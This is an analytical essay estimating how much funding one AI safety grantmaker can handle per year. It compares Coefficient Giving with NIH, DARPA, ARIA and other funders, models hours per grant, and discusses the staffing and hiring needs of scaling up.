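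People on the same team divide their weeks differently. Abbey Chaver, the security grantmaker, splits her time about equally between meetings, research and writing. Trevor Levin, who works on US policy, described a Tuesday with an hour-long call with an applicant, a couple of hours of email, a conversation with another funder, a call with a grantee and two hours finishing a grant write-up. Bakerlee may be investigating 6 to 12 grants at any one time, in varying depth. If each took two months, like the ERA grant, that would be 36 to 72 investigations a year. Some would end in rejection, and others, like the one for the graduate, might take only a few days.

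Longview Philanthropy's *US AI Policy Grantmaker* describes a similar mix of duties for grantmakers, who can investigate a grant very briefly when it doesn't need more. Some also advise donors through calls, meetings and written recommendations. Coefficient is doing more of this work too. Its partnerships team grew from two people to ten in 2025, and Levin's Tuesday included discussing a possible joint investigation with an outside funder. As these funders direct more money from other donors, their grantmakers may have to spend more time explaining each grant to people who didn't help choose it.

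## Calculating a realistic budget per AI safety grantmaker

Coefficient Giving's $23 million per AI grant staff member and NIH's $21 million per program officer look similar, but only NIH's figure covers a single year. A fair comparison would use annual dollars and count the same kinds of staff at every funder.

### The benchmarks on one basis

The table first gives dollars per year per member of program staff. The next column also counts grants management staff and, at NIH, scientific review officers. The last column also counts outside reviewers' labour for the three funders where an estimate is possible.

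| Funder | Program staff only | With support staff | With outside reviewers |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIH, 2023 | $21M | $13M | $9M to $10M |
| NSF, 2024 | $12M | $9M | $5M to $6M |
| Gates, 2025 | $7M | $6M | – |
| Wellcome, average of 2023/24 and 2024/25 | $4M to $9M | $3M to $7M | $3M to $5M |
| Packard, 2025 | $6M | $5M | – |
| Median foundation in CEP's data, 2026 | $3M | $2M | – |
| Coefficient Giving, AI only, 2026 | $12M to $16M | $7M to $9M | – |

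Most rows needed at least one adjustment:

- NIH's dollars are already yearly, so they stay as they were.
- NSF's dollars cover only its ordinary grants, at most $6.1 billion, and leave out facilities and running costs. The number of officers is the 2016 count of 506.
- Gates's dollars are grants paid plus charitable contracts. The row assumes that 45% of its employees are program staff, as at CEP's median foundation.
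- Wellcome's dollars are the average value of two years' new awards, about $1.8 billion. Its program staff could be anywhere from 20% to 45% of 1,000 employees.
- Packard and the median foundation report dollars awarded, which match yearly payments only if their giving is steady.
- NSF and the foundations don't publish comparable counts of grants management staff, so their rows borrow NIH's ratio of 0.3 for each program officer.
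- Wellcome's reviewers are the 36 FTE estimated earlier, doubled to allow for meetings.

The Coefficient row depends on how long its grants last. Its commitments were $168 million in 2024, $351 million in 2025 and an expected $1 billion in 2026. If every grant pays out in equal parts over two calendar years, starting with the year of approval, payments in 2026 would be half of $351 million plus half of $1 billion, or $676 million. With three-year grants, they would be a third of the three years' combined commitments, or $506 million. Dividing by 43 AI grant staff gives $12 million to $16 million per person. But 43 is a count from late in the year. If the average for 2026 was nearer 30, the range would be $17 million to $23 million.

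Coefficient's grantmakers probably each handle somewhat less money per year than NIH's officers, though the amounts could be about the same. If commitments levelled off at $1 billion, payments would catch up within two or three years and reach $23 million per person without anyone working faster.

A small AI safety funder without its own review or grants staff should probably use the last column.

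### Staff who design their own programmes

NIH and NSF officers mostly choose among proposals that scientists send them. Active grantmaking is closer to the work of DARPA, the US military's research agency, and the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), which borrowed much of DARPA's approach. Both hire technical experts for a few years and let them decide what a programme should try to achieve before anyone applies.

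DARPA program managers have a lot of autonomy and can take risks on new ideas, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency*. They think up the programs, set the milestones and work closely with the research teams. DARPA's *Program Managers* says they typically serve less than five years.

DARPA had a budget of $4.32 billion in fiscal 2026, and the president has requested $5.04 billion for 2027. DARPA doesn't give a current number of programme managers alongside those figures, but its *Our Research* page, archived in 2016, put the number at about 100, with roughly 250 active programmes lasting three to five years on average. If the number of managers hasn't changed, the 2026 budget comes to $43 million per manager. With 80 managers it would be $54 million, and with 120, $36 million. These figures are slightly too high because the budget also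 pays for the agency's own running costs.

Based on 2016 figures, each DARPA manager ran two or three programmes at a time. If programmes last four years, the agency starts about 62 a year, so a manager starts one about every 19 months. At the 2026 budget, an average programme would cost about $17 million a year, or $69 million over its life. A manager can therefore spend a large sum while making very few decisions about what to start, though each programme also requires decisions about which teams to fund and whether to continue.

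DARPA's program managers have support staff. *Think Beyond the Impossible* (Ryan, 2025), a talk for potential recruits, lists "Science, Engineering, and Technical Assistance" staff as a separate job category from program managers, civilian employees, military staff and fellows. If, for illustration, each manager had three supporting staff, $43 million per manager would become about $11 million per person. A funder copying DARPA's dollars per manager would therefore also have to copy its level of support.

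ARIA is much smaller and publishes better figures. Wikipedia's *Advanced Research and Invention Agency* counts eight Programme Directors in the first cohort, who joined in October 2023, and eight in the second. ARIA's *Annual Report + Accounts 2025—26* (2026) doesn't state the total but names eight people from the second cohort, who joined in April 2025. The table assumes all 16 posts were filled in the later year and converts pounds at $1.30.

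| ARIA, year to March | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Programme Directors | 8 | about 16 |
| New funding agreements | £295M | £221M |
| Research spending | £16.5M | £128.5M |
| New agreements per director | $48M | $18M |
| Research spending per director | $2.7M | $10M |

In the year to March 2025, ARIA's directors committed almost 18 times as much as the agency spent on research, because it had only just started making agreements. Treating the $48 million as a normal workload would therefore overestimate what a director could sustain. Spending per director should rise as more programmes start, but new agreements fell by a quarter even as the number of directors doubled.

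ARIA had an average of 71 FTE in the year to March 2026, or about three and a half other staff for every director. It also relies on outside contractors who work within its teams. Across the whole agency, research spending was about $2.3 million per FTE, in the same range as Packard. Its 15 programmes support more than 200 research teams, or around 13 per director, compared with 38.5 awards per program officer at NIH. ARIA answered 96% of the quarterly reports it received within 30 working days. If every team reports each quarter, each director's programme receives about 50 reports a year.

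### ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme

ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme funds AI safety work, specifically tools that let AI systems write software and models together with mathematical proofs that they meet a specification. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* gives the programme's budget as £59 million. The programme runs from mid-2024 to the end of 2027 under one Programme Director, currently Nora Ammann. Over three and a half years, that is about $22 million a year, almost the same as NIH's figure per officer.

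Designing the programme took much more work than choosing among finished proposals would have. ARIA published a thesis setting out its goals, then ran separate calls for mathematical theory, software infrastructure, ways for people and AI to work together, social and legal questions, and applications. It also planned to give £18 million to a single non-profit to develop machine learning methods. It offered to fund up to five teams for three and a half months to write full proposals, then cancelled the award.

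Ammann explains in *Safeguarded AI* that the programme moved the £18 million (31% of the budget) into tools because AI had progressed faster than expected. This may well have been the right decision, since the programme would otherwise have paid for work that newer AI models had made less useful. But the programme had to do some of the design and selection work twice, and a model based on hours per successful grant would not count the repeated work.

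New hires can also take a long time to start spending, as ARIA's experience shows. Applications for its third cohort of directors opened in August 2026, and the cohort will start in May 2027 (Fisher 2026, *Become an ARIA Programme Director*). Past cohorts spent their first months defining a field before they designed a programme. Of the eight directors who joined in April 2025, two were still developing their first programme when ARIA published its accounts in July 2026, and one of those was on extended leave. ARIA's *Opportunity spaces* reports that the agency will now define fields in advance, so that new directors can look for researchers from their first day.

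This is very different from Coefficient's estimate that a new grantmaker would likely move over $30 million in the first year. Coefficient's hires can start with renewals and applications that are already waiting, while ARIA's directors start with almost nothing. An AI safety funder that hires people mainly to create new organisations should expect those hires' first year to look more like that of ARIA's directors.

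### How many hours a grant takes

Another way to estimate a grantmaker's budget is to start from their time:

- Dollars per grantmaker = hours available for grants ÷ hours per grant × mean grant size

Julian Hazell guessed that he spent a third of his time at Coefficient on work other than grantmaking. Subtracting a third from a full-time year of 1,800 hours leaves 1,200 hours for grants. The mean grant on Coefficient's public lists for 2025 was $1.76 million. At 40 hours per grant, one person could make 30 grants of that size a year, worth about $53 million. At 100 hours per grant, they could make 12, worth about $21 million.

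No AI safety funder seems to have published how many hours its staff spend on a grant. Dividing the same 1,200 hours by the number of new grants each person makes in a year gives a rough estimate. The table's entry for Packard is based on the assumption that the foundation funds nearly all the applications it invites.

| Funder | New grants per person per year | Hours per grant |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient's technical AI safety team, 2025 | at least 67 | 18 or less |
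| NSF, 2016 | 23 | 51 |
| Packard, 2025 | about 14 | 86 |
| NIH, 2024 | 9 to 10 | about 126 |

These hours include everything officers do for grants, such as reading proposals they reject and monitoring awards from earlier years, so they spend less time than this investigating each successful proposal. The Coefficient figure could be too low if other teams did some of the work or if the investigators worked very long weeks. But Chris Bakerlee, who works on Coefficient's biosecurity team, has a similar 17 to 33 hours for each investigation if he completes 36 to 72 a year.

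Coefficient Giving took 12 days over Jacob Tsimerman's $10 million grant. That period contains at most ten working days, so one person working normal hours could have spent no more than about 80 hours on the grant. Most of the older funders' figures fall between 40 and 100 hours per grant, while Coefficient's typical grants seem to take less time.

The budget per grantmaker depends as much on grant size as on hours. The next table adds two other mean grant sizes from Coefficient, $785,000 for its technical team in 2025 and $3.3 million for its public lists in 2026.

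| Hours per grant | Grants a year | Mean grant $785,000 | Mean grant $1.76M | Mean grant $3.3M |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18 | 67 | $52M | $117M | $220M |
| 40 | 30 | $24M | $53M | $99M |
| 100 | 12 | $9M | $21M | $40M |
| 200 | 6 | $5M | $11M | $20M |

These figures are commitments, not yearly payments. Those on the right-hand side of the table are too high if large grants need more work than small ones, as they surely do. If a $785,000 grant takes 40 hours and a $3.3 million grant takes 80, moving to the larger grants would raise a grantmaker's total from $24 million to $50 million, not to $99 million.

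The formula accounts for rejected proposals and monitoring only if the hours per grant include them. For each grant, a grantmaker might spend 40 hours investigating the successful proposal, three hours on each of four rejected proposals, and five hours a year on monitoring for two years. That makes 62 hours per grant, and the total falls from $53 million to $34 million.

### Renewals and active work

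The mix of grant types makes a bigger difference. The next table uses guesses of 20 hours for a renewal, 50 for a new application, and 200 for an active grant. All grants are $1.76 million, so that only the mix changes.

| Out of every four grants | Mean hours | Grants a year | Committed a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two renewals, two applications | 35 | 34 | $60M |
| Two renewals, one application, one active | 73 | 17 | $29M |
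| One renewal, one application, two active | 118 | 10 | $18M |
| Four active | 200 | 6 | $11M |

If just one grant in four is active, the total falls by half. This would explain why people at the same funder could honestly give very different figures for how much money one grantmaker distributes.

ARIA provides a weak check on the 200 hours. If a director spends a year's 1,200 hours designing a programme that funds 13 teams, that is about 90 hours per team, not counting time spent choosing them. So 200 hours may be too many when one plan leads to a dozen grants, but it could be far too few for a project that needs one particular founder, since a grantmaker may approach many people who say no.

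Active grants can also be much larger than average. Six grants the size of Tsimerman's would total $60 million, as much as the portfolio with no active grants. Coefficient Giving seems to want more grants like this. In September 2026 it launched Project Tailwind to find and fund founders of ambitious AI safety organisations, and it thinks many people at leading AI companies could do more good by starting one. It also described staff time as the main limit on doing more.

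But a very large first grant only postpones some of the work. Someone later has to check whether the new organisation can hire people and do good research, and decide whether to renew. A grantmaker with six new organisations has to do this for all six at once.

### Staff needed for $1 billion and $5 billion a year

The estimates so far suggest three possible annual budgets per grantmaker for planning. $10 million is close to ARIA's research spending per director and to the time model's result for someone who does only active grantmaking. $20 million is close to the figures for NIH and Safeguarded AI, and to the model's result at 100 hours per grant. $50 million is roughly the figure for Coefficient's technical team in 2025 and the model's result at 40 hours per grant.

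| Dollars per grantmaker | Grantmakers for $1 billion | Grantmakers for $5 billion |
|---|---|---|
| $10M | 100 | 500 |
| $20M | 50 | 250 |
| $50M | 20 | 100 |

Coefficient and Longview together have 53 people working on AI grants. At the middle load, that is about enough for $1 billion a year, but $5 billion would require about 250 people. To reach 250 in two years, the two funders would have to add almost 200 people and replace those who leave. If a fifth left each year, they would have to hire about 130 people a year. In May 2026, Coefficient's AI teams extended a hiring deadline because they hadn't had enough applications.

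New grantmakers also need managers. Luke Muehlhauser, who leads one of Coefficient's AI teams, says that generalist roles often suit people straight out of university, but that the team can hire only a limited number of them before it needs more experienced managers. If one manager can supervise six grantmakers, 250 grantmakers would need about 42 managers.

The number of grants management staff depends more on the number of grants. If the average grant is $1.76 million, $1 billion a year pays for about 570 grants. If each lasts two years, about 1,140 are active at any time, which would take nine employees at NIH's ratio of 131 awards per grants management employee. A budget of $5 billion a year would take 43 employees. These staffing levels may be too low for a funder with many foreign or newly founded grantees, which need more legal checks.

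Outside review would be cheap if the funder asked for it only on proposals it was about to approve. Three five-hour reviews for each of the 570 grants would take about 8,500 hours. At $100 an hour, that would cost $850,000, less than 0.1% of the $1 billion. Finding independent reviewers would be harder, because many experts in AI safety work for grantees or hope to become grantees themselves.

Salaries are also a small part of the budget. At the Gates Foundation's average cost of $326,000 per employee, 250 grantmakers would cost $82 million a year, or 1.6% of a $5 billion budget. The full cost is higher because of support staff, offices and legal work. ARIA spent £23.7 million on staff and other operating costs in the year to March 2026, or about $1.9 million per Programme Director. Going from 250 grantmakers to 500 would cost between 1.6% and 10% of the budget, depending on how much support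 each new person needs.

For a funder choosing between the middle and low loads, halving each grantmaker's workload would be worth the money, even at ARIA's costs, if it made the grants more than 10% better on average. Hiring more grantmakers also has a downside besides the expense, because many of the people who would be good at the job could do useful research or run an organisation instead.

### Could part-time recommenders do the job?

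Scott Alexander, a blogger who has sometimes been a recommender for the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF), doubts that Coefficient needs so many more grantmakers. In May 2026 he questioned its claim that money goes unspent when it hires too few. He thought Palisade, Apollo, METR, MATS and Tarbell could each use another $10 million well, even by Coefficient's standards, though he said he hadn't thought these examples through and meant them as a proof of concept.

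Alexander also pointed out that SFF hires people who know the field, often without long experience in AI safety, to look into organisations for a month or two and then recommend millions of dollars in grants. He argued that either this works and Coefficient should be able to do the same, or SFF is doing harm and should stop. He couldn't see how SFF could be doing good while Coefficient was short of grantmakers and those organisations still needed money.

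The time model mostly supports his claim about speed. Five grants at 40 hours each would take 200 hours, so one grantmaker could award his figure of $50 million in a sixth of the year's grant time. SFF's pace is also plausible, since the earlier estimate of $32 million per FTE for its recommenders falls between the middle and high loads.

Muehlhauser replied with several reasons why an organisation that Coefficient likes might still need money:

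- It may want to rely less on Coefficient, and money from other funders is scarcer.
- It could put more money to good use, but not good enough to meet Coefficient's bar for funding.
- Its plans may have grown since its last grant, and Coefficient can't re-examine every grantee every few months.
- It may be waiting for Coefficient to look at a renewal or expansion, with nobody free to do it.

He added that some organisations may have had a large grant approved that outsiders didn't know about yet. Another participant noted that Coefficient had funded almost all of Alexander's five, most of them within the past year, though perhaps not at the level he had in mind.

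Hiring more grantmakers would help grantees whose plans have grown and those waiting for a renewal, but not organisations that want money from someone else or whose extra spending falls below the funding bar. If most of the gaps are of the last two kinds, Alexander's examples neither show that Coefficient is slow nor support its case for more staff.

Coefficient's position is weakest on the renewals that are waiting for review. If a renewal takes 20 hours, the grantmaker's time costs about $5,400 at Gates's average cost per employee. Leaving a good $1.76 million renewal unexamined for months to save that much seems like a mistake, unless the grantmaker is doing something more valuable. Coefficient could try hiring a few experienced people part time to prepare renewals for a permanent staff member to approve.

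There may be more possibilities than Alexander's two. SFF's grants could do some good and still fall below Coefficient's bar. SFF's job could also be easy partly because Coefficient has already done some of it. Muehlhauser says Coefficient had previously funded many of the latest SFF grantees, so a recommender can rely on track records that exist because another funder took a risk. He also says he knows things about some grantees that make him less keen on them, and he wonders whether recommenders with more time would have made the same choices.

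His strongest argument is that most of the extra staff time on his team will probably go into strategy and active grantmaking. As far as he knows, SFF does almost none of that and instead responds to applications. If so, SFF's speed shows how fast people can move money to existing organisations but is weak evidence about creating new ones.

How much this matters depends on the share of money that can usefully go to existing organisations. Suppose a funder with a $1 billion budget spends half on renewals and simple applications, at $50 million per grantmaker, and half on active grants, at $10 million per grantmaker. It would need 10 grantmakers for the simple half and 50 for the active half. Even if part-time recommenders took over all the simple grants, it would still need the other 50 grantmakers. But if 90% of the money could go to simple grants, the funder would need only 28 grantmakers,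 and part-time recommenders could do the work of 18 of them.

To settle the question, Alexander would need to show that existing organisations could use most of the money at or above Coefficient's bar, and that quick recommendations are reliable. SFF could give some of its past applications to full-time grantmakers without telling them its decisions, then check later whether they or its recommenders had chosen better. The test would need to include new organisations, because a recommender can do well with famous ones just by knowing their reputation.

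Coefficient would need to show how much of the unmet need it sees is due to a lack of staff. It could publish the total value of funding gaps under each of Muehlhauser's reasons, along with how long grantees wait for renewals. It would also need to show that active grants are worth the extra hours, by comparing what new organisations achieve with what the same staff time could have done for existing ones. Another participant suggested that Coefficient tell SFF which of Muehlhauser's reasons applies to each applicant. That would take very little effort and would help SFF's recommenders avoid grants that Coefficient was about to make anyway.
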